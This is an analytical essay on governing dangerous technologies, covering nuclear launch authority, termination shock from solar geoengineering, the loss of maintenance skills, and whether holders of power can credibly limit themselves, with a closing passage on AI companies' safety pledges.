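Daniel Deudney calls nuclear weapons intrinsically despotic. In *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*, Doyle (2013) quotes his three reasons: decisions about using them must be fast, one person makes those decisions, and the people affected have no representation at that moment. Deudney adds that a lone decision-maker is fallible and corruptible, which makes nuclear use more likely. To limit such powers, he proposes a union of states that restrain one another.

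He also admits that this despotism has not spread to the rest of politics. Leaders of nuclear democracies still lose elections and court cases. Doyle explains that nuclear deterrence, unlike conventional war, has not required governments to mobilise whole societies, although he thinks fear of nuclear terrorism has encouraged more surveillance. It probably also helps that a president who can threaten Moscow with the bomb can't use it in everyday government, for example to win an argument with Congress.

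### Can voters control nuclear weapons?

Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons are always incompatible with democracy, though she thinks people could control them much more democratically than they do now. Her article in *Perspectives on Politics* defines democracy by how people make decisions rather than what they decide. Citizens might control policy by electing representatives, organising pressure groups, or taking part directly.

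Some of the obstacles she describes come from strategic choices. Giving one person the power to launch makes sense mainly if a state insists on retaliating quickly. Deterrence also encourages politicians to bluff. If most voters want to threaten nuclear retaliation but never carry it out, a candidate who openly promised this would weaken the threat. He therefore has to sound like a candidate who would launch, and voters can't tell the two apart. Secrecy makes it hard to judge leaders afterwards. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, by which time most of the officials involved are dead.

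A government could remove many of these obstacles by accepting slower retaliation, or by assuming that merely having nuclear weapons is enough to deter an attack. Van Buuren thinks other problems would remain under any strategy. A nuclear war would move too fast for citizens to withdraw their consent, and could destroy the elections and courts they might use to punish those responsible. It could also harm people worldwide, most of whom have no vote in any nuclear state.

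The last of these reasons would also apply to many things besides nuclear weapons. Carbon emissions, for example, affect foreigners who have no vote, yet few people would call power stations incompatible with democracy. Van Buuren accepts that such limits are not unique to nuclear weapons. Her argument about destroying accountability is stronger, because voters can replace a government that has made a terrible mistake on energy, but there might be no elections after a nuclear war.

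Even if she is right, an undemocratic arrangement might be safe. A committee of unelected officials who could each veto a launch would fail most of her tests, but it might be less likely to start a war than an elected president acting alone.

### Arkhipov and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans didn't know it had a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow and stiflingly hot. According to Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer, talked him out of it.

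Historians dispute how close the captain came to firing. Orlov told his story publicly about 40 years later, and other officers from the mission doubted parts of it. In 1997 Arkhipov himself said the danger came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired nearby, which a captain could easily have mistaken for an attack. Accounts differ on whether the rules required Arkhipov's consent. He was chief of staff for a group of four submarines and happened to be travelling on this one.

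On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when its new satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought the United States was unlikely to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles and he did not trust the system. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

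Petrov, who is often called the man who saved the world, had no power to launch anything. His job was to assess warnings and pass them on. Some specialists, including Pavel Podvig, doubt that Soviet leaders would have retaliated without confirmation from ground radar, which detected no missiles. Others think the danger was greater because relations were so tense. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

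Arkhipov's story offers some support for giving more people a veto, because one officer's objection may have been enough to prevent a launch. But the officers weren't judging independently, since they were in the same hot submarine and heard the same explosions. Arkhipov's presence was also lucky. The other three submarines had nuclear torpedoes too, and he could not have restrained their captains.

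Petrov's story is better evidence for checking warnings against independent sources. One officer with a working radar could have found an error that ten officers watching the same satellite signal might all have missed.

Two disputed incidents can't show how often vetoes work. The stronger argument for vetoes is that wrongly agreeing to fire is much worse than wrongly refusing. An officer who wrongly agrees could start a nuclear war. If he wrongly refuses to retaliate, he loses a chance to destroy weapons the enemy has not yet used, which might have prevented later attacks, but retaliation couldn't have stopped the missiles already on their way. Apart from that, the main value of retaliation is in deterring an attack beforehand, and an enemy who knew that several people had to agree to it would still have to fear that they would.

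### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is reassuring, but it is compatible with quite a high yearly risk. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war would have been 0.99^80, or about 45%.

Suppose someone began by thinking that four possible yearly risks were equally likely. The table shows how the 80 years should change their mind.

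| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Likelihood before the 80 years | Likelihood after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 25% | 63% |
| 1% | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| 3% | 9% | 25% | 6% |
| 5% | 2% | 25% | 1% |

The record counts strongly against a risk of 5% a year, but it only about doubles the odds of 0.1% relative to 1%. Whether the risk is 0.1% or 1% matters a great deal for the future. After seeing the record, this person would put the chance of another 80 years without nuclear war at about 72%. *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida, 2025) says that expecting deterrence to work without fail for that long asks too much of people and machines. At 0.1% a year it probably would work for that long, but the record gives little reason to be confident that the risk is that low.

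The real risk has also changed from year to year. Most of it may have come from a few crises, in which case we can learn little from the quiet years. If each of ten crises carried a 5% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war would be 60%, even with no risk at any other time.

The run of years without nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety if such a war would kill everyone, because anyone alive to study the record would find no such war, however dangerous the world had been. But most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so the absence of any nuclear war is still some evidence of safety. For the same reason, a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war would mean a much lower yearly risk of extinction.

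We can't tell from this record whether concentrated launch authority has made the world safer. Every nuclear state whose rules we know has given the decision to very few people, so we can't compare them with one that requires broad agreement. We also can't know how the Cold War would have gone with one nuclear power, or with none.

### Technologies that don't resemble the bomb

The nuclear record is an especially poor guide to technologies that many people could afford. Countries have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, including South Africa's brief possession. If 10,000 people each had a technology as dangerous as the bomb, they would reach the same total in less than three weeks. As in Sotos's model, a risk per holder that is tolerable with a few holders could be far too high with thousands.

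Making a bomb also requires materials that governments can try to guard. Baruch called control of uranium and thorium a keystone of his plan, and inspectors still look for enrichment plants. Somebody has to build, store and maintain each warhead, while AI models and viruses are much easier to copy. Inspectors might confirm that a country had dismantled every warhead it declared, but they could never be sure of finding every copy of an AI model. Ease of copying could make a monopoly on such a technology easier to break, but it could also make harmful use much harder to stop once the monopoly is broken.

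People choose the targets of nuclear missiles and decide when to launch them. Arkhipov could argue with his captain because the torpedo would stay in its tube until someone fired it. If a machine could act without an order, a person would have to notice what it was doing and stop it in time, so having many people who could refuse to start it might no longer be enough.

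## What happens when safety depends on constant maintenance?

Nuclear weapons need regular upkeep. Most modern warheads contain tritium, a radioactive gas that makes the explosion bigger, and about 5.5% of it decays every year. If a government stopped replacing it, its warheads might eventually not work properly. Control that depends on this kind of upkeep is easier to reverse, because it can lapse and because the people who do the work can refuse.

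Protection can need upkeep too. A city below sea level floods if nobody runs its pumps, so its survival depends on the people who do. Ideally, a tyrant's weapons would be hard to maintain and a city's pumps would be easy to maintain, but both may depend on the same power grid and engineers.

### The leverage of people who keep things running

In May 1974 Protestant workers in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. Workers at the power stations cut the electricity supply, and the British army had too few technicians to run the stations. The government fell within two weeks. Its ministers were drawn from an elected assembly, so workers who maintain a vital system do not always use their leverage to protect people from bad rulers.

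About 13,000 American air traffic controllers had much less success when they went on strike in 1981. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept most flights running. Maintainers have little leverage if the system can keep running, even poorly, until their replacements learn the job, and a lot if it would fail before then.

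Countries can have the same kind of leverage over each other. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, point out that India's armed forces rely heavily on Russia for equipment, spare parts and maintenance. Russia increasingly depends on China, so they think China could arrange for India's supplies to be cut off. But this might not work quickly. After Iran's revolution in 1979, the United States stopped supplying parts for the 79 F-14 fighters Iran had bought. Iran kept some of them flying for decades by smuggling parts, making its own, and taking them from other aircraft.

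### Termination shock

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight into space. In the most studied version, high-flying aircraft would release sulphur compounds that form tiny reflective particles in the stratosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) stresses that such methods can only mask the warming from greenhouse gases without fixing its cause. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If they stopped, the temperature would climb rapidly towards what it would have been without geoengineering. Researchers call this rapid warming "termination shock".

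Estimates vary of how fast the planet would warm if solar geoengineering suddenly stopped. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) cites a 2007 study by Matthews and Caldeira that found warming up to 20 times as fast as today's. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) gives a rate of about 2°C per decade, or ten times the current rate. According to *What is termination shock*, SRM360's introduction for general readers, the rebound would take about a decade, and warming in that time could be several times as fast as under climate change alone.

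The danger of suddenly stopping solar geoengineering depends largely on how much warming the particles were offsetting. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, report that after a sudden change in the energy reaching the Earth, about a quarter of the eventual warming arrives within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century. Ending a programme that offset 4°C of warming would therefore add about 2°C in ten years. Ending one that offset 0.4°C would add about 0.2°C, which is roughly the fastest warming per decade expected under an optimistic emissions scenario. So they think a programme could provide a few tenths of a degree of cooling and still be stopped safely overnight.

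A larger programme could also stop safely, but only if it wound down slowly. Parker and Irvine calculate that a phase-out would have to take 50 years for every degree of cooling to keep the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade. Stardust, a company developing the technology, published a white paper, *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026), that calls for systems that operators can phase down over "years to a decade". At Parker and Irvine's rate, a decade is long enough to remove only about 0.2°C of cooling.

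If emissions continue while the particles mask the warming they cause, the shock from stopping grows every year. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model, treats the hidden warming as "ecological debt" and termination shock as a default on that debt. In the model, geoengineering by itself discourages research on removing carbon dioxide from the air, because it lowers the carbon prices that would reward inventors. The risk of termination partly restores the incentive for this research, because removing carbon dioxide reduces the debt.

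Some kinds of protection last longer than others after the work stops. In *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention*, Tanaka, Xiong and colleagues (2026) modelled three programmes that cooled the Earth equally and then wound down over five years. The temperature rebounded fastest after solar geoengineering ended. It also rebounded completely after methane removal ended, but more slowly, because extra methane takes about 12 years to clear from the atmosphere. It rebounded only partly after carbon dioxide removal ended, since the model assumed that the stored carbon would stay stored. People protected by carbon removal therefore depend much less on its operators continuing the work.

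The world may already have had a small termination shock by accident. In 2020, new fuel rules cut sulphur dioxide emissions from international shipping by about 80%. This pollution had been harming people's lungs, but it had also been unintentionally cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Abrupt reduction in shipping emission as an inadvertent geoengineering termination shock* that the cut produced substantial warming. Other researchers have estimated a smaller effect.

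### Could somebody else restart the cooling?

Parker and Irvine think termination shock is much less likely than most writers assume, because a short interruption wouldn't cause one. It would take over eight months for half the particles to disappear, and the oceans would delay the warming further. Any country with spare aircraft could use that time to take over. Parker and Irvine estimate that a very large programme would cost about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run. If a disaster destroyed 70% of the American or Chinese economy, either country could still pay for the programme with less than 1% of what was left. The Second World War, by comparison, reduced Europe's economic output by 21%.

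Baum and colleagues agree that people would have a strong incentive to keep going. They worry about a disaster so large that nobody could, such as a nuclear war or a very deadly pandemic. Termination shock would then strike people who were already struggling to survive, a combination they call a double catastrophe. They imagine survivors in isolated farming communities that have run out of fuel and fertiliser. Such communities might manage in a stable climate, since people farmed by hand for most of history. But if the temperature rose by several degrees per decade, farmers might not know what to plant each year, or might lack the right seeds.

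Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction in the worst case. They call their discussion exploratory and admit that even the comparison with ordinary climate change is open to question, because a society that had used geoengineering to avoid decades of warming might be stronger when disaster came and survive better despite the shock.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Baum and colleagues accept that other countries could restart the cooling after a local disaster, and Parker and Irvine accept that a global disaster might leave no country able to do so. Parker and Irvine add that a global disaster would also disrupt farming and medicine, which people also depend on. The main question is therefore how likely one event is to disable every capable country for many months.

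Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, think termination shock is likelier than Parker and Irvine suggest. The main risk they add is a solar storm like the one in 1859, which could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics around the world at the same time. They cite estimates that put the chance of such a storm at between 0.46% and 20.3% over about a decade, and the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. They also doubt that governments would act sensibly just because doing so was cheap. During the COVID-19 pandemic, another three billion doses of vaccine would have cost at most $120 billion and brought benefits worth $17.4 trillion, but production stayed far too low. Still, Tang and Kemp conclude that only the very worst disasters, combined with heavy use of geoengineering, would cause a severe termination shock.

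Parker and Irvine's argument also depends on several countries being able to take over. Horton and colleagues count about ten that could develop the aircraft needed to cool the Earth by 1°C by the middle of the century. But nobody has built these aircraft, and several hundred might be needed. A country that could design a fleet in ten years could not help in an emergency that left eight months to respond, so the spare aircraft would have to exist already.

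Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China could carry out such a programme against strong opposition. That would matter less in an emergency, when most countries would probably welcome a restart. But if both superpowers wanted the programme to end, the other eight countries would probably have to accept that.

### How much do backups help?

If a protective system has one maintainer, who has a 1% chance of failing in any year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If it has three maintainers who fail independently, and any one of them can do the whole job, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance of lasting 1,000 years then rises to about 99.9%.

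That figure assumes somebody replaces each failed maintainer within the year. If nobody ever replaced them, the system would last about 183 years on average, compared with 100 years for a single maintainer. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be only about 0.01%. If finding a replacement took ten years on average, that chance would be about 80%.

The maintainers' failures also have to be independent, and Tang and Kemp doubt that they would be. The last column of the table adds a 0.05% annual chance of an event that disables every maintainer at once.

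| Number of maintainers | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | With a shared cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 90% | 55% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 61% |
| 4 | 99.999% | 61% |

Adding a fourth maintainer makes practically no difference when all of them share a risk. Halving the shared risk would help much more, raising the chance that three maintainers last the full period to about 78%. Protecting some of the aircraft's electronics against solar storms might achieve this. The 0.05% annual risk is only an illustration, but it is close to the lowest solar storm estimate, about 0.046% a year. Needing the protection for less time helps even more. With the 0.05% risk, three maintainers would have a 95% chance of lasting a century.

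Backups also make a system harder to stop on purpose. If any one of three countries can keep the cooling going, all three must agree to end it. Parker and Irvine call such backups a double-edged sword, because they make termination shock less likely but could leave poor countries unable to end a programme that was ruining their harvests. Suppose instead that one country makes the aircraft, another supplies the particles and a third provides the forecasts, and the system needs all three. Each country then has a veto because no other can take its place, but for the same reason the system has only about a 5% chance of lasting a century.

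### Forgetting how to do it

Anyone who takes over maintenance also has to know how to do it. From 1975 to 1989, a plant in Tennessee made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for nuclear warheads. When the US government later set out to refurbish the W76 warhead, it no longer knew how to make Fogbank. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that officials had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the experts had retired or left.

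Engineers built a new plant and tried to repeat the old process for making Fogbank, but the material kept coming out wrong. According to an account from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they thought they were doing might have left it out. The problem added $69 million to the cost of the programme and delayed it by at least a year.

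In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented" if their designers retired without training successors, because so much of the skill is unwritten. The case of Fogbank, a material used in American warheads, supports their point about unwritten skill. But the Americans did relearn how to make it, so forgetting may only delay a dangerous technology. For a protective technology, a delay can be fatal. Relearning Fogbank took years, and a world that relied on reflective particles to limit warming would have only months to relearn how to make them.

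A much older case comes from Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Early Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but their descendants had given up both by the time Europeans arrived. They also lacked the boomerangs and fishing nets that people on the mainland used. In a 2004 paper, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the island's population of a few thousand was too small to keep difficult skills alive.

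In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better, and a larger population is more likely to include one of those few. If *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far a typical learner falls short and *β* is how widely the results vary, average skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

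The skill declines if this is negative, which happens when *N* is less than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). A skill for which *α* is seven times *β* needs about 600 learners to survive, while a harder one, for which *α* is nine times *β*, needs about 4,500. An isolated population might therefore lose its difficult skills but keep its simple ones.

Dwight Read, another anthropologist, replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools may have suited their needs. He found that hunter-gatherers' tools varied more with their environments than with their population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that neither the archaeological record nor studies of recent peoples show that population size explains such changes. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because hunting seals and wallabies gave them more food for less work. Both explanations could be partly right, since people may stop using a skill for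 good reasons and later find that nobody remembers it.

Whatever the cause, Tasmanians survived the loss of bone tools and these other skills for thousands of years, until British colonists killed or displaced most of them in the nineteenth century. A population that depended on a technology to keep its climate stable could not lose it as safely. If one institution ran that technology for the whole world, there might be no outsiders who knew how to run it.

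### When upkeep costs too much

People may also know how to maintain their society but lack the resources to do it. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and infrastructure, all of which they must support every year. They tend to start with the solutions that achieve the most for the fewest resources, so later ones require more and achieve less. Eventually upkeep uses so many resources that few are left for emergencies, and some people may be better off if the system collapses.

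Tainter's best-known example is Rome. Conquest paid for itself at first, and after seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC, the Romans stopped taxing themselves. But once the easy conquests were over, they had to pay for garrisons and officials out of each year's taxes. Emperors covered shortfalls by putting less silver in the coins, which were almost pure under Augustus and less than 5% silver by about 270. Later emperors enlarged the army and raised taxes, and some peasants abandoned their land.

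Tainter's theory is hard to test because nobody has a good way to measure a society's complexity or its benefits. The eastern half of the Roman Empire had many of the same burdens as the western half and lasted almost a thousand years longer. Tainter thinks it survived partly by simplifying, for example by giving soldiers land instead of paying them fully in cash. New inventions and energy sources can also reduce the resources needed for upkeep.

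Solar geoengineering, at $12.5 billion a year, would be unlikely to exhaust a society by itself. The danger Tainter describes would come from depending on many such systems at once. If upkeep takes 5% of what an economy produces, and grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 2%, its share will double in about 71 years. People would start skipping some maintenance long before it consumed the whole economy. They would probably cut spare aircraft and training first, since nobody would notice their absence in a normal year. Tang and Kemp similarly argue that strong backups are rare today because of pressure to cut costs.

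### Who should do the upkeep?

A central body might pay for upkeep more reliably than anyone else. Baum and colleagues think that a geoengineering programme run by a global institution would last longer than one run by a single country or a billionaire, because it would have more money, better experts and fewer opponents. A lone operator might go bankrupt, lose power or change their mind.

But they think the global programme would fail more catastrophically. It could run long enough to hide a great deal of warming, and only an enormous disaster could stop it, which would leave few people able to restart it. If a lone operator's programme failed, the rest of the world would probably be intact, so other countries could restart the cooling, even if they had always opposed it, and then phase it out gradually.

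Several independent maintainers could combine some of the advantages of both. In the earlier example, three maintainers with a shared risk had a 61% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A central body five times as reliable as any one of them, with a 0.2% chance of failing each year, would have only a 14% chance. However, each of the three might neglect the work in the hope that the others would do it. A common fund could pay them all, but a cut to it could then stop all three at once.

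Machines that maintained themselves would avoid some of these problems. A pandemic would be less likely to stop them, although a solar storm might be worse for them than for human workers. They would also make people less vulnerable to bad government. An incompetent ruler may neglect the pumps or drive away the engineers who understand them, but pumps that maintained themselves would still keep the city dry.

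Machines that can maintain the pumps could also maintain a ruler's weapons and surveillance system. He would no longer have to fear a strike like the one in Northern Ireland, and nobody could count on his equipment wearing out. It would be safer to automate maintenance of the pumps and leave the weapons dependent on people who can refuse to service them, but a ruler who feared his own technicians would want to automate maintenance of the weapons first.

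## Can the holders of a powerful technology limit themselves?

If a ruler's weapons maintained themselves and nobody could refuse to work for him, the only limits left might be the ones he set himself. Governments and companies sometimes limit themselves by giving up a weapon or accepting rules they could have rejected. But anyone free to adopt a limit is usually free to drop it later, so it is not obvious why others should rely on it.

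### Why hold back?

Moral rules such as "love thy neighbour" mostly concern people who are alive at the same time and near one another. In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) argued that such rules were enough while human power was small. Farmers and fishermen did not seem able to do lasting harm to the land or sea, and nobody blamed well-meaning people for distant effects they hadn't intended. The effects of modern technology spread around the world, accumulate over generations, and are often irreversible. Jonas concluded that our responsibilities now extend to the survival of future people and the natural world they will need.

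Jonas was especially worried that our ability to act exceeds our ability to predict the results. He thought people had a duty to recognise this ignorance, and that it made "self-policing" more necessary. In a 1979 book he went further and said that when the stakes are very high, we should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. This rule can't settle every decision, because doing nothing often has a bad forecast too. A country that stopped studying viruses for fear of an accident might have no vaccine in the next pandemic. The rule works best for a power that could end humanity and that nobody needs for protection.

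Jonas explains why powerful people ought to restrain themselves, but he gives them little selfish reason to do so. Richard Heinberg, who writes about energy and the environment, offers one in Post Carbon Institute's *Optimum Power*. Under what he calls the "optimum power principle", he claims that natural and human systems tend to give up some power now to have more over a longer period. For example, the human body sweats when it gets too hot, and a governor on a steam engine partly closes a valve when the engine runs too fast. Heinberg also suggests that we may have found no civilisations elsewhere in the universe because the lasting ones chose to limit their power.

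Heinberg's examples show that limits are useful, but not that rivals will adopt them. An engineer fits the governor to a steam engine, but nobody is in a position to impose limits on a group of competing states. The organs of a body also live or die together, whereas one state may gain from another's restraint. Heinberg distinguishes voluntary limits from those imposed by the environment, as when field mice multiply in a wet year and many die once normal weather returns.

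### Losing to a neighbour who doesn't hold back

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984) imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. They can all have peace if they all choose it. But if one sets out to conquer the rest, it may destroy a neighbour, absorb it, or drive it away. A neighbour that successfully defends itself has to become more like the aggressor. In every case the aggressor's ways spread. "No one is free to choose peace," Schmookler writes, but anyone can force the struggle for power on everybody else.

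Heinberg and Schmookler could both be right, because an aggressor may conquer its neighbours before it collapses. Suppose a restrained society has one unrestrained neighbour. Each year, the neighbour has a 2% chance of collapsing from its own excesses and a 1% chance of conquering the restrained society. The restrained society then has a two-in-three chance of outlasting its neighbour. If it has ten such neighbours, and their fortunes are independent, its chance of outlasting them all is under 2%.

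Schmookler doesn't think this selection is quick or that it settles every event. Weaker societies may survive beside stronger ones for centuries, and he thinks people could regain control of their future by designing systems that restrain power. His parable applies only to limits that put a society at a disadvantage. A tribe loses very little by giving up a weapon that is as likely to hurt its own side as the enemy's.

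In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) dismissed banning particular technologies as a "pseudosolution". He had helped the United States develop the hydrogen bomb and was then a member of its Atomic Energy Commission. He rejected bans even though he believed that technology was outgrowing the Earth, because its effects now crossed national borders and could no longer spread into empty territory.

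Von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate for long. He said that even military secrecy kept dangerous knowledge separate for perhaps five years. A country that broke a ban on a technology could gain an advantage, so the ban would have to be enforced everywhere. A world authority strong enough to do that could exist only if countries had already settled their differences. He also thought a ban went against the spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept one only after the disasters they feared had happened. He would have preferred to abolish war, but was not confident that would happen either. The remaining option he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

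His argument is serious, but he was too sure that prohibition would fail. Seventeen years later, governments agreed to ban a whole class of weapons, and at least one major power complied.

### What makes a promise believable?

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore him if he begs to be released. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster used this story to explain how a person can bind his future self. Ulysses's promise to stay on the ship was believable because he gave other people the means to enforce it before he was tempted to break it.

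Elster later became more doubtful about applying the story to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he quoted a Norwegian historian's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. A government that writes a constitution may mainly want to restrict its successors. A country also has no separate group like Ulysses's crew to hold it to its limits, so whoever set the limits may be able to remove them.

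A simple condition describes when a selfish holder will keep a promise. If he would gain *G* by breaking it, others have a chance *p* of finding out, and they would then make him lose *L*, he does better to keep it when

*p* × *L* > *G*

If a holder of the technology would gain 10 by breaking a promise to limit himself and lose 30 if caught, others need more than a one-in-three chance of catching him to deter him. If they can't see what he does, or can't punish him, only his conscience can stop him. The gain can also grow after he makes the promise, so a promise that was easy to keep in the first year may be very tempting to break in the fifth.

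The economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast gave the best-known historical example of rulers accepting limits on their power in 1989. England's Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money and removed judges who opposed them, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying many of his creditors. In the revolution of 1688, Parliament showed that it could remove a king by replacing James II with William and Mary. Parliament then met every year and controlled taxation, and an act of 1701 prevented kings from dismissing judges at will. William accepted these limits partly because he needed money for a war with France, so his acceptance was only partly voluntary.

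Lenders responded to these limits. The English government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate it paid fell from as much as 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast argued that the government could borrow more because it could no longer easily cheat its lenders. In 2006, however, Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that interest rates had stayed high and unstable for four decades after the revolution, so any benefit came slowly. They also found that Britain did not borrow more cheaply than some countries with weaker protection for property.

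If North and Weingast are even partly right, some limits on power make its holder stronger, a possibility Schmookler's parable leaves out. A king who could not default on his debts could raise a bigger army than one who could. But the people who enforced the limits were mostly landowners and merchants, who had much less reason to enforce promises made to anyone else.

### Japan's guns

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that Japan then gave up this advanced weapon and returned to the sword. From 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns concentrated gunmaking in a few places, required official permission for orders, and gradually bought fewer guns. Perrin thought the samurai disliked a weapon that let a barely trained peasant kill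 a skilled swordsman. He hoped the story would show that countries could give up nuclear weapons too.

Historians have corrected much of Perrin's account. The shoguns and the regional lords kept guns in their armouries, and both sides used them in a rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38. David Howell argued in 2009 that guns were also common in villages, where farmers used them to drive wild animals from their crops. Armies needed few new guns mainly because the civil wars had ended.

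The shoguns limited the spread of guns, but mostly by restricting other people rather than themselves. Licensing the gunsmiths made it harder for a rival lord to build up an arsenal, while the shogun, who had a near-monopoly, could still order what he wanted. These limits also depended on the absence of foreign rivals. Once American warships arrived, the shogunate and the lords hurried to get modern guns.

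### Two promises about biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. By 1973 it had destroyed its stockpile and turned part of its main research centre, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, into a cancer laboratory. It kept a programme of defensive research.

The American government gave up little that it needed when it renounced biological weapons. Germs act slowly and can spread in unexpected directions, and the United States could already threaten any attacker with nuclear weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that cheap weapons of mass destruction would mainly help weaker countries, so the United States would gain if nobody had them. But American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could work across large areas.

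Even the president could not be sure that his own officials would obey the order to destroy toxin stocks. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA officers had secretly kept about 11 grams of a deadly shellfish toxin. A few people could violate the order with only a refrigerator, without any planning by senior leaders.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, extended the ban to every country that joined, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 the Russian president,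 Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

The Soviet leaders risked little by breaking their promise. Outsiders had no right to visit the laboratories, and much of the equipment could also have made vaccines, the difficulty von Neumann had pointed out. According to former Soviet scientists, many people in the programme also assumed that the Americans were cheating. A country that really does limit itself may therefore have little effect on its rivals if nobody can check that it has done so.

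As far as anyone knows, the United States has kept its promise for 57 years and has not suffered for its restraint, contrary to what Schmookler's parable might lead us to expect. But American restraint could not protect humanity from the Soviet programme, which prepared smallpox for use in war. If both programmes had been equally likely to cause a catastrophe, ending the American one would have halved the danger, but the expansion of the Soviet one may have cancelled much of that benefit.

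### South Africa's bombs

South Africa's white minority government secretly built six nuclear bombs. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, had them dismantled in 1990 and 1991. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

By then, the bombs had lost most of their purpose. The government had feared a Soviet-backed attack, but Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola and the Cold War was ending. Giving up the bombs would also help South Africa escape its international isolation. Many observers suspected that the government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the black majority government that would soon replace it. If so, de Klerk was partly binding his successors, as Elster's historian would have expected.

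Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the sites and compared the enrichment plant's records with the uranium that remained. They found no sign that South Africa had hidden any. Before they arrived, officials had destroyed the bomb designs and many other documents, which made the bombs harder to rebuild but also made it harder to confirm what had existed. The government kept the uranium, so it could reverse the decision more easily than a country starting from nothing. It has not done so in more than 30 years, and no neighbour has a bomb that might give it a reason to.

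### Promises by AI companies

AI companies have made similar promises while facing strong rivals. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, but it removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

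This follows the logic of Schmookler's parable. At most one company can be well ahead of all the others, and leads in AI have been short, so a promise with this condition will rarely require anyone to stop. Anthropic's business had also grown enormously since 2023, so a pause would have cost far more. Nobody outside the company could enforce the original pledge.

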